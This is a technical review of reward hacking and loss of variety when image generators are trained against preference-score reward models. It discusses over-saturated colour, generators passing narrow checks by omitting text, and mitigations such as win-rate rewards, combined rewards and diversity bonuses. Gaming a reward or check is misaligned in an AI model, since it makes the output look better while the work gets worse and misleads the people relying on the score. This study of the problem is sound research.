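An automated procedure refined the question given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 200 generated images, some flawed and some intact. The model's weights did not change. The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The procedure found the images that the model got wrong, used them to rewrite the question, kept the best versions and repeated the process. One optimised question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

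Hong and colleagues then trained Janus-Pro on HPS and ArtifactReward together. GPT-4o rated the results on a benchmark called WISE, where higher is better.

| Generator | Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Consistency with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| | HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
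| Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters | None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| | HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

HPS improved the small generator on all three measures but reduced the realism of the larger one. Even a flawed reward may help a weak generator because it has so much room to improve. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in both cases but lowered aesthetic quality by 0.06 to 0.07, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. Aesthetic quality did not fall when they added ArtifactReward to the object detector rather than to HPS, which fits that explanation.

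### Targeted data and broad coverage

HPS could not distinguish intact images from broken ones, even though HPSv2's training data contains almost 800,000 choices. A reward built from about 200 labelled images usually could. The comparison has two weaknesses, which make it weaker evidence for targeted data over broad coverage than it appears.

First, much of ArtifactReward's detection ability must come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a far larger backbone than HPSv2. The test does not include the same model with its original question, so the contribution of the 200 images is unknown. It also leaves out HPSv3, which would have shown what broad preference data can do with a backbone of similar size. Second, it is unclear from the test description whether the 202 pairs are separate from the images used to tune the question.

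ImageReward's result also fits poorly with the idea that training on images from more varied generators helps a reward model detect flaws. ImageReward learned from fewer pairs and fewer generators than HPSv2, but it was 15 points more accurate on this test. Its annotators rated fidelity before ranking the images, which may have drawn their attention to broken shapes. This explanation is only a guess, because the two models also have different backbones.

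Ban and colleagues had less success with targeted rewards. They trained a generator on a preference score and two measures of fit to the prompt, then examined 205 of its failures. The generator repeatedly added unrequested, garbled text, such as nonsense strings on a napkin, and turned illustrations into photographs. For each of these two faults, they wrote a question to detect it and had a vision-language model answer it.

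Rewarding images for passing the detectors' checks lowered the trained generator's win rate against the original from 64.2% to 52.6% with the preference score trained on Arena votes, and from 58.1% to 41.9% with PickScore. Using the detectors only to cancel a flawed image's preference reward worked much better, with win rates of 63.5% and 57.1%, but still brought no overall gain. It did raise the share of wins due to clean lettering from 3% to 9%.

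The difference may arise because a generator can pass a narrow check without improving the picture, for example by leaving out all text. A bonus for passing reinforces that shortcut, while a cancelled reward does not. Targeted data also helps only with known faults, whereas broad preference data could in principle discourage faults nobody has identified, if enough of them appear in losing images.

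### How small score gaps steer training

Some reward hacking may come from the way GRPO uses scores. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that images made for one prompt often get almost the same score, and that GRPO magnifies these small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their standard deviation is 0.00112, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same advantages. If the small scores are HPSv2 cosines, which are multiplied by about 100 to predict preferences, people would prefer the best image to the worst only about 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage". They show that the size of the training update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, so the same difference in score has a larger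 effect when the group's scores are closer together.

Random errors in the scores should partly cancel over thousands of groups, but consistent errors will not. If a reward model adds 0.001 for slightly richer colour and four images are otherwise equally good, colour alone decides their order. Training then reinforces the most colourful image as strongly as if it were far better. The problem could get worse during training, because real differences in quality within a group shrink as the generator becomes more consistent.

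To test their account, Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on several rewards, with eight images per prompt. All eight started from the same noise and differed only through randomness added later, which probably made their scores closer than usual. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at about step 160 and the colours became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, the images more slowly became unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which would explain the earlier collapse. The two reward models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot confirm the explanation.

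A developer who checked one preference score against others could have missed the problems that training caused. After training on HPSv2, the generator's score for following prompts on Wang and colleagues' benchmark fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and its score for following a requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2, but PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score all rose slightly. After training on UnifiedReward, all of these measures improved even though the images became darker.

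### Replacing scores with win rates

Pref-GRPO compares the images in a group two at a time. UnifiedReward-Think picks the better image in each pair, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons, which raised the time spent on rewards from three to seven seconds per training step.

The generator trained this way scored 69.5 for following prompts, compared with 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward scores. Wang and colleagues saw neither the dark drift nor the over-saturation. Randomly reversing 10% of the judge's choices lowered the prompt-following score only to 67.9.

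Pref-GRPO changes both the judge and the form of the reward, so Wang and colleagues ran a control that kept UnifiedReward's scores but turned them into win rates. This greatly reduced the darkening but raised the prompt-following score only from 63.6 to 64.3. Pref-GRPO raised it by 5.8 points, so about 5.1 of those points came from the new judge.

GRPO magnifies small gaps between scores, but this can hardly explain why the control succeeds, because the same magnification occurs with win rates. The four scores from 0.300 to 0.303 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The division cancels the larger spread of win rates that Wang and colleagues emphasise.

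Win rates limit the influence of an unusually high score, as in Lee and colleagues' method. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven others that are close together, its advantage is about 2.65 when calculated from raw scores. With win rates and no ties, the highest possible advantage is 1.53. An image that scores high because of a quirk in the reward model therefore has less effect on the generator. This may be why the darkening slowed, although nobody has tested this.

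Dividing by a group's standard deviation can make a reward model's errors more harmful when the group's scores are nearly equal, but reward hacking also happens without this division. Ban and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts instead, so a group of nearly equal scores produces only small advantages. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, it still followed prompts less and less well.

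### Which biases come from the preference data?

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test of where biases come from. They built a reward model from the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3 but replaced the vision-language backbone with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They then trained a separate copy of that generator on each reward model's scores, with matching settings and a KL penalty.

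Generators trained with HPSv3 scores made brighter, more saturated images with higher contrast. Those trained with DiT-Reward could make muted images, and sometimes added faces that did not belong. Since the preference data was the same, the backbone or some other feature of the reward model must also contribute to the colour bias.

By the end of both runs, faces and objects had become stiff and front-facing, and invented details had piled up. Visible hacking appeared around step 1,020 in both runs. These shared faults could come from the shared preference data, but the runs also used the same generator and training method. Yang and colleagues identified all these biases by looking at the images and did not count how often each occurred.

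The table sets out what is known about the origin of each bias.

| Change in the images | Reward model | Link to the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy, over-saturated colour | HPSv2, HPSv3 | Partly tested: the same data with another backbone led to muted colour |
| Unrequested or idealised people | HPSv3, DiT-Reward | Conjecture, though both models learned from the same data |
| Stiff, frontal composition | HPSv3, DiT-Reward | Conjecture, for the same reason |
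| Unnatural darkness | UnifiedReward | Untested |
| Photographs instead of illustrations | Reward model trained on Arena votes | Untested |
| Sexual or violent content | PickScore, as a suspicion | Conjecture |

Glossy colour is the best-documented bias. Training with HPSv2 as the reward produced it in both Janus-Pro and FLUX.1-dev, which work very differently, so it is unlikely to be specific to one generator. The preference data could contribute. If people usually choose the more vivid of two ordinary pictures, a reward model learns to score vividness highly. It learns that pictures can be too vivid only if the data also include garish pictures that lose their comparisons. None of these studies tested this by adding such pairs and repeating the training.

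As a simpler precaution, Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of every image by up to 5% while training their reward model on Arena votes. The alterations were meant to make small differences in colour a less reliable clue to the winner. Over-saturation was not one of the two recurring faults in their audit, but they did not report a version trained without the alterations, so the alterations may not explain this result.

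There is less evidence on unrequested people. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image from a generator trained on HPSv3 that scored highly, partly because of attractive, human-centred details, even though it broke specific requirements of the prompt. This is one example, but it fits with the extra faces from DiT-Reward and with the finding that HPSv3 and other reward models score attractive faces higher. The bias may come from the people who chose the images, perhaps especially the Midjourney users. Counting how often the image with a person wins in HPDv3 would be a first test of this.

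When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, Ban and colleagues found that the original FLUX.2-dev produced it, while the trained version drifted towards a photograph. One might expect preference data to push generators towards illustration instead, since so many prompts from Stable Diffusion users mention ArtStation. The difference may arise because the Arena votes come from different people and concern newer generators. However, the training run also included rewards for fit to the prompt, so it is not certain that the preference score caused the drift.

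PickScore might reward sexual or violent images if Pick-a-Pic's users often requested and chose them. The reported results of the training runs described here don't include how often the trained generators made such images.

Broad training data did not prevent reward hacking in Ban and colleagues' experiments. Their Arena reward model was trained on images from far more generators than PickScore was, but when each was the only reward for FLUX.2-dev, the two judges disagreed about which gave better results. Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured the Arena reward model, while GPT-5.4 favoured PickScore, which had a win rate of 51.7% against the original generator, compared with 41.7% for the Arena reward model. Both rewards seriously damaged a stronger generator, Ideogram 4. Judged by Gemini, its win rate against the original was 33.4% with PickScore and 26.6% with the Arena reward model, and GPT-5.4 ranked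 the two in the same order. The reward models also have very different backbones, so these results do not show that broad data is harmful.

### Is the training method to blame?

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that reward hacking has a deeper cause than errors in the reward. Natural images occupy a tiny region, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pictures, most of which look like static. Han and colleagues argue that preference training can push a generator's output off this manifold.

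In theory, this should not happen. With a score r and a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an image ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Ideal training multiplies each image's original probability by some factor, so an image that the original generator could never make keeps a probability of zero. Such training can only make existing images more or less common. In practice, training changes the path from noise to an image, and the new path can end at an image the original generator could never make.

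Han and colleagues showed this with points on a curved surface in three dimensions. The preferred points were on two bumps and the rejected ones were in a dip. They trained a small generator with FlowDPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without a reward model. With the weakest restraint, 92% of the generated points were above or below the bumps, and none were on the surface. With much stronger restraint, 88% stayed on the surface, but only 43% reached the bumps.

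FlowDPO makes the generator more accurate at reproducing preferred examples and less accurate at reproducing rejected ones. Most ways of reproducing an example less accurately move points off the surface. ThermoDPO, Han and colleagues' alternative, adds a penalty for reproducing the preferred examples badly. About 93% of its points reached the bumps and 92% stayed on the surface.

They found a similar pattern with real images. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for accurate lettering gave these results:

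| Training | Lettering accuracy | Correct objects (GenEval) | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |

FlowDPO improved the lettering but made almost everything else worse. ThermoDPO avoided this damage, but so did the simpler method of fine-tuning on the preferred images, which beat ThermoDPO on everything except lettering. In a small human comparison on 30 prompts, people generally thought ThermoDPO's images looked better than those from the other methods.

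This account has not been tested on the kind of training that produced the over-saturated images. Han and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs about lettering, whereas GRPO scores new images throughout training. Their theorem shows that a training step leaves the manifold if the step has a component pointing away from it, but not how often that happens. They suggest that drift would be hard to notice with a reward such as PickScore, which judges the whole picture, because the images could still look good. If so, it is less clear why the drift would matter to a user.

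Both the training method and the preference data may contribute to this exploitation. The training method can lead a generator to produce images unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model then determines whether they score well. HPSv3's score fell when FlowDPO damaged the images, so it could detect at least that kind of damage. More varied training data might help a reward model detect other kinds. But the poor images in today's wide-spectrum data come mostly from old, weak generators, and their faults may not resemble those of a strong generator that has learned to exploit a score.

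### Combining rewards

A generator should find it harder to exploit several rewards at once if their errors differ, but the results so far are mixed. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, but the over-saturation and broken shapes remained. Wang and colleagues found that training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 alone made it follow prompts less well. When they added a CLIP score, it followed prompts slightly better than before training (61.8 against 61.3), but the images still showed signs of hacking.

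*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures partly to weak reward models. The team measured how well four scores predicted human choices and classed CLIP (60% accuracy) and HPS (73%) as weak, and ICT and HP (both about 88%) as strong. The same team had earlier developed the ICT score and one of the two datasets used in this test, so the results may overstate the strong models' accuracy.

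In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo was trained by following the gradients of the scores directly, without GRPO. After training on HPS alone, 13.7% of new images beat the original generator's on all four scores. Training on four weighted sums of all the scores gave between 12.4% and 13.4%, so adding the other three rewards did not help. With equal weights, HPS improved on 83% of images and the CLIP score on only 47%, which suggests that HPS dominated the sum.

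Ba and colleagues also argue that using a single target for all prompts causes hacking, because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The usual loss is a constant target minus the weighted scores, so its gradient keeps pushing scores up even when a prompt's images are already as good as they can be. This continued push is the problem, rather than the target's value, which does not affect the gradient.

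Their remedy sets a separate stopping point for each prompt. Before training, the original generator makes 50 images for the prompt. The method keeps the scores of the images that no other image matches or beats on every reward, and training moves weaker images towards those scores. Because the original generator has already reached these scores, using them as targets should also limit the drift that Han and colleagues describe. A vision-language model checks for signs of collapse and removes the reward responsible. Once only strong rewards remain, training may go beyond the original scores.

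With this method, 17.1% of images improved on all four scores. Human judges preferred its images to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons, to those from a generator trained on HP alone in 61%, and to those from one trained on a weighted sum in 80%. Ba and colleagues describe a study with 300 prompts, but every published percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 93, so each figure may rest on only 93 comparisons. Even then, the advantage over the original generator is clear, but the advantage over HP alone is much less certain.

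The best evidence for combining rewards comes from Ban and colleagues, because the public judged their final generator. In their automatic tests, FLUX.2-dev won 36.6% of comparisons against the original generator when trained only with a reward for including what the prompt requested, and 50.7% when trained only with the Arena preference score. Training with both raised the win rate to 58.9%. Adding a penalty for unrequested content, applied only to prompts that had to be followed strictly, raised it to 64.2%. Averaging the weights of this generator and the one trained with fault detectors raised it to 66.0%.

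The averaged generator gained 69 rating points over the original in blind votes on the Arena website, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The same preference score had barely improved the generator when used alone. The gain came from adding rewards that measured something the preference score largely missed, and the preference data stayed the same.

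## Why training against a score makes images more alike

Training a generator to maximise a preference score can make its images more alike even if the score is perfectly accurate. When most people slightly prefer one style, images in that style score a little higher, and training can lead the generator to produce that style almost every time. Errors in the score can reduce variety further, but better preference data can reduce only the loss of variety caused by those errors.

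### The best result under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original generator makes image x, and p(x) the probability after training. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

E[r(x)] − β E[log(p(x) / p₀(x))]

where r is the score and E is the average over images from the trained generator. To find the best p, define a new distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

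where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and putting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β E[log(p(x) / p*(x))]

Z does not depend on p. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. The best possible result is therefore p*. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for image generators.

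The constant Z disappears when one compares two images, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, do:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = (p₀(x₁) / p₀(x₂)) × e^((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

As β approaches zero, the probability of any lower-scoring image approaches zero relative to that of the best one. If only one image has the highest score, the generator ends up making only that image, whatever the starting noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents the same result as a theorem about language models.

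If several images tie for the highest score, even a penalty close to zero keeps them in their original proportions. With no penalty, every mixture of them scores equally well, including a single image repeated every time. In practice, reinforcement learning often settles on a few of many equally rewarding options, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

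### How a 60% preference becomes 98% of the images

Suppose a generator draws half its armadillos as watercolours and half as cartoons, and 60% of people prefer the watercolours. To keep the example simple, suppose too that all the images in one style are equally good. An accurate Bradley–Terry score puts the watercolours log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, above the cartoons. The formula then gives these shares:

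| Penalty strength β | Odds of a watercolour | Share of watercolours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | Practically 100% |

The output happens to match people's tastes when β is 1. When β is 0.1, only about one image in 59 is a cartoon, even though 40% of people prefer cartoons and the reward model's scores are accurate.

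Varied preference data alone therefore cannot guarantee varied images. A broader group of annotators might show that the true split is 55 to 45, but with any uneven split, a weak enough penalty lets the model produce the preferred kind of image almost every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the same argument with a 51-to-49 split between two answers from a language model. They show that the bias toward the preferred answer remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

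Longer training has much the same effect as a weaker penalty. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe training without a penalty as a competition between styles:

dw/dt = w × (average score of the style − average score of all images)

Here w is a style's share of the output and t is training time. For the two armadillo styles, the equation gives odds of e^(0.405t) for a watercolour, so t takes the place of 1/β in the earlier formula. The share of watercolours is 60% at t = 1 and 98% at t = 10. Stopping training early can preserve variety without changing the score.

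Setting β to 1 does not work in every case. If only 20% of the original generator's armadillos were watercolours, the same score and penalty would raise their share to 27%, well below the 60% of people who prefer them. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly the output spreads over the possibilities. The ideal probability is then proportional to e^r, which gives a 60-to-40 split whatever the original proportions were. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch between the outputs and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. The method may be harder to apply to images, because nearly all possible images look like static and all of those would need very low scores.

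The right β also depends on the scale of the score. On PickScore's cosine scale, before multiplication by about 100, a 60-to-40 preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.004. A β of 0.1 would raise the share of watercolours from 50% to 51%.

GRPO rescales scores within each group, which can also amplify a slight preference much more than the formula suggests. In a group of four watercolours and four cartoons, the watercolours get an advantage of +1 and the cartoons −1, whether 51% or 90% of people prefer the watercolours. The effect is weaker in real groups, where images of the same style also differ in score.

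### When better data would help

Now suppose that people are evenly divided between watercolours and cartoons, but the reward model scores watercolours 0.405 higher for their richer colour. With β at 0.1, watercolours again make up 98% of the output. This time, better data could prevent the imbalance. If the training data contained enough pairs in which cartoons won half the time, the gap in scores would shrink to zero and the generator would keep making both styles equally often.

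Because the images alone are not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right, a researcher would have to ask people to compare the styles and check whether the score gap matches their choices.

Majority labels inflate score gaps, so they can also exaggerate a real difference in taste. With nine judges per pair, majority labels would widen the score gap for a 60-to-40 preference from 0.405 to 1.0. Keeping the individual votes would correct this, but watercolours would still score higher.

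### Why a KL penalty may not restore lost variety

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty has a practical weakness as well. Training estimates its direction from images that the current generator makes:

E[∇log p(x) × (r(x) − β log(p(x) / p₀(x)))]

The term ∇log p(x) is the change to the network that would make image x more likely. The score makes high-scoring images more likely, and the penalty counteracts this when an image has become much more common than it was. But an image contributes only if it appears in the sample. If the output is 98% watercolours and 2% cartoons, a group of eight images has no cartoon in it 85% of the time. At 99.9% watercolours, 99% of groups have no cartoon, and the training data contain almost nothing that could make cartoons more common again.

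The score's influence on these two styles weakens at the same rate, so the ideal balance between them does not change. But the missing samples make recovery very slow once training has overshot that balance.

Liu and colleagues' own method, DRIFT, makes three changes to GRPO. It first generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and keeps the half that forms the tightest visual cluster, to drop outliers whose extreme scores would have too much influence. In a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeping 8 of 16 images preserved more variety than training on all 16, even though the 8 were more alike. The extra images made training 28% slower.

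DRIFT also adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt. The noise is strongest in the early steps, when a picture's layout takes shape, and fades later. Adding it only after training had no noticeable benefit.

Finally, DRIFT gives each image a bonus for its average visual distance from the rest of its group. The method caps the bonus because a garbled image also differs greatly from the rest of its group. It then standardises the bonus separately from the score, multiplies it by 0.5 or 0.6 and adds it to the image's advantage. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore, the bonus alone raised variety by 50% at a similar score, compared with 24% for the clustering and 9% for the noise. All three together raised it by 84%.

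DRIFT's bonus changes which generator is best, although Liu and colleagues offer a proof that it does not. The proof relies on a classic result about bonuses that cancel out over a whole run, but DRIFT's bonus leaves a total equal to the variety of the finished image. With a weight of 0.5, an image that scores 0.9 and has a variety of 0.5 totals 1.15, which beats an image that scores 1.0 and has no variety. This change in the optimum is probably why the bonus helps.

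### Measuring variety and what DRIFT preserved

The simplest way to measure variety is to generate many images from one prompt and average the distances between all pairs. Liu and colleagues generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and measured distance with DreamSim, a network tuned on human judgements of visual similarity.

They also used recall and the Vendi score. Recall is the share of the original generator's images that have a close match among the new ones. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between images, finds the table's eigenvalues, scales them to add up to 1 and calculates

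Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ log λ)

where λ is each scaled eigenvalue. If all watercolours were identical, all cartoons were identical and the two styles had nothing in common, the eigenvalues would be the two styles' shares. The Vendi score would be 2 for an even split, 1.96 for 60 to 40, and 1.1 for 98 to 2.

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on PickScore or HPSv2. Variety is the DreamSim distance, and both scores use a scale from 0 to 1.

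| Training | Variety (PickScore run) | PickScore | Variety (HPSv2 run) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 0.173 | 0.647 | 0.232 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.735 | 0.387 | 0.772 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.741 | 0.403 | 0.791 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.854 | 0.410 | 0.822 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.859 | 0.407 | 0.825 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.913 | 0.446 | 0.900 |

GRPO removed about 40% of the original variety with either reward. DRIFT removed 27% with PickScore and 31% with HPSv2, and reached higher scores. GRPO therefore lost more variety than was necessary to improve the score.

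All the trained versions were still far less varied than the original generator. After training on HPSv2, none of them produced close matches for even a tenth of the original generator's images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept more of its variety with DRIFT, losing about 24% compared with 43% to 49% with GRPO, but its training prompts were just 45 common animals.

The KL penalty had little effect in these runs, but its strength was only 0.001, so the runs do not show what a stronger penalty would do. The evaluation also relied on automatic measures, and the scores in the table come from the same reward models that guided training, so these results cannot show whether people would prefer DRIFT's images.

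### Testing whether a generator can still vary on request

A generator that makes only watercolours by default might still draw a cartoon if someone asks for one. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four kinds of variety. The paper uses the term "preference mode collapse" for a loss of variety caused by training on a preference score.

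| Kind of variety | What the prompts specify | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and one of 40 physical features | Average similarity between faces, so lower is better |
| Style | One of 27 art styles | Range of real paintings that the images resemble, relative to a set of other real paintings |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one kind | One minus the average overlap of the objects' positions in images for the same prompt |
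| Tone | Brightness, contrast or saturation | Sum of the standard deviations of these three properties |

For the style measure, Chen and colleagues find the closest real painting to each generated image and count how many different paintings come up. They then estimate what the count would be with unlimited images. A score of 1 would mean the generator covers as much of the collection as the other real paintings do.

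The layout measure can count a generator's mistakes as variety because it divides the overlap by the larger of the two images' object counts. If a prompt asks for three boats, a generator that draws two in one image and four in another gets credit for variety.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, using several methods. D²-Align is their own.

| Training | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | HPS-v2.1 score |
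|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest score but lost three-quarters of the original generator's range of styles and more than half its range of tones. It drew nearly the same face for people described differently, and it did not follow prompts for dark or black-and-white images. DanceGRPO had the same problems to a lesser degree.

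Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of images from five generators and chose the generator that best delivered the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, more often than DanceGRPO (10.3%) or Flow-GRPO (7.7%). They chose D²-Align most often for all four kinds of variety, including 33.7% of the time for tone and 37.3% for style.

### Correcting the score without new preference data

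The reward model HPS-v2.1 gave a high score to a glossy, heavily rendered image even though the prompt asked for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. For D²-Align, Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a general adjustment to the reward model's embedding of the prompt.

1. Freeze the generator and the reward model, and create an adjustable list of numbers, b, as long as the text embedding e.
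2. Add b to e and subtract b from e, then scale both results to length 1. Call them e₊ and e₋.
3. Combine them into a corrected embedding, e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋).
4. Score images from the frozen generator against the corrected embedding, and adjust b to raise their scores. Repeat for 3,000 steps.
5. Freeze b and train the generator for 20 steps to raise the corrected score.

Without the scaling in the second step, the corrected embedding would be e + 2b, and the corrected score would be the original score plus twice the inner product of b and the image's embedding. The correction therefore works roughly like a bonus for certain visual features, whatever the prompt.

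This procedure uses no human choices. The fourth step raises the scores of whatever the original generator produces, so b should come to represent what those images have in common. Chen and colleagues describe the correction as removing the reward model's bias. It may also restrain the generator, much like a KL penalty, because a generator that drifts towards unusually glossy images would lose part of the added score.

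D²-Align's generator trained for only 20 steps, while the GRPO generators trained for 300, so its results alone do not show that the correction preserves variety. A better test is the DanceGRPO run that changed only the reward. The correction raised its style score from 0.130 to 0.205 and its tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the original generator's. But with the correction, training raised the HPS-v2.1 score only from 0.310 to 0.319, compared with 0.361 without it. Some of the variety may have survived because the generator moved less towards what HPS-v2.1 rewards. A comparison at equal HPS-v2.1 scores would help settle this.

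The run shows that preference data with the same flaws need not produce the same loss of variety. The data may still have contributed to the problem, since the preference for glossy images may have come from the annotators' choices and the correction may have offset it afterwards.

### Rewarding rare images and penalising suspicious ones

DiverseGRPO sorts the images for each prompt into visual clusters and gives a larger bonus to those in smaller clusters. The bonus is √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the cluster. If 16 images form clusters of 12 and 4, each image in the large cluster gets a bonus of 1.15 and each in the small one gets 2. The method then adds 0.7 times the bonus to the image's score.

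DiverseGRPO also changes when the KL penalty applies. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps in making an image accounts for about two-thirds of the variety. The usual penalty is weakest in those steps because its formula divides by the amount of random noise, which is largest at the start. DiverseGRPO removes that division for the first four steps and drops the penalty afterwards.

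Compared with Flow-GRPO without a penalty, this raised the DreamSim distance by 18.8% when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore and by 13.9% when it trained on HPSv3. Image quality, measured by four automatic scores, rose slightly in both cases. In the DRIFT experiments, the gain over GRPO was similar with PickScore, at about 17%, but only 5% with HPSv2.

GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the images that rank much higher under the training reward than under two other scores, which is about a tenth of them. This targets suspected errors and leaves the rest free to change. It also updates the comparison generator from time to time, so the penalty does not tie training to an outdated starting point. To preserve variety, it multiplies an image's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, but only when the advantage is positive, so that a bad image gets no benefit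 from being unusual.

He and colleagues tested GARDO mainly on rewards for drawing the right objects or legible text. In the object test, the original generator scored 0.63 for accuracy and 21.84 for variety. GRPO without a penalty raised accuracy to 0.95 but cut variety to 15.6. GARDO reached the same accuracy with a variety score of 24.95, or 19.98 without the nearest-neighbour adjustment.

Some methods try to increase variety within a single image. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes one, DisCo, which compares all the faces in a group picture and penalises those that look too similar.

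### The objective or the reward model?

In the DRIFT paper, Liu and colleagues say the loss of variety comes from the training objective itself, while Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reward model's biases. Both explanations could be true, and the two groups' experiments measure different things.

DRIFT's tests compare images made from the same prompt. An accurate score could make those images more alike, as in the armadillo example. Three of DivGenBench's four measures instead compare images made from prompts that ask for different things. An accurate score should not make these images converge, because people who ask for a black-and-white picture presumably do not want a colourful one. When Flow-GRPO's generator fails to follow such requests, it is probably because the score gives too little weight to the prompt. The generator's accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images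 contain the right objects, also fell from 0.66 to 0.52. The score's bias could still reflect real choices by annotators who cared more about how an image looked than how well it matched the prompt.

GARDO's object test supports the other explanation. Its reward checks objects and does not directly favour glossy colour or a particular face, but variety still fell by 29% under GRPO. Images can therefore become more alike without a biased preference score. The object checker may have had its own biases, since plain scenes are probably easier to pass.

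The same test also shows that a strong enough KL penalty can preserve variety. With β at 0.01 and no division by the group's standard deviation, variety stayed at 21.73, almost the original level. However, the model learned more slowly, reaching an accuracy of only 0.81 after the same number of steps. Removing the division alone raised variety only from 15.6 to 15.9.

Training against a score can still make images more alike after the reward model's bias is corrected. D²-Align's corrected score still rates some images higher than others for every prompt, so enough training without a penalty should eventually favour a few top-scoring images. Twenty training steps are too few to show how long the extra variety would last.

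## Training runs that compare reward models built on different data

In published training runs, image generators trained with newer reward models, which were built on broader data, have given better results than those trained with older ones. But in every case the reward models also had different backbones and training methods, and either could explain the improvement. A generator trained with HPSv3 added fewer unrequested ornaments than one trained with HPSv2. People preferred images from a generator trained with HPSv3++ to those from one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

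### HPSv3 and three older rewards

Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 four times with DanceGRPO, for 300 iterations each. They kept DanceGRPO's default settings and changed only the reward model (ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or HPSv3). They judged that all four rewards made the images more attractive, and that HPSv3 gave more natural colours, smoother light and fewer distortions. The generator trained with HPSv2 tended to add meaningless accessories, objects the prompt didn't mention and spots of decorative light, which they consider reward hacking.

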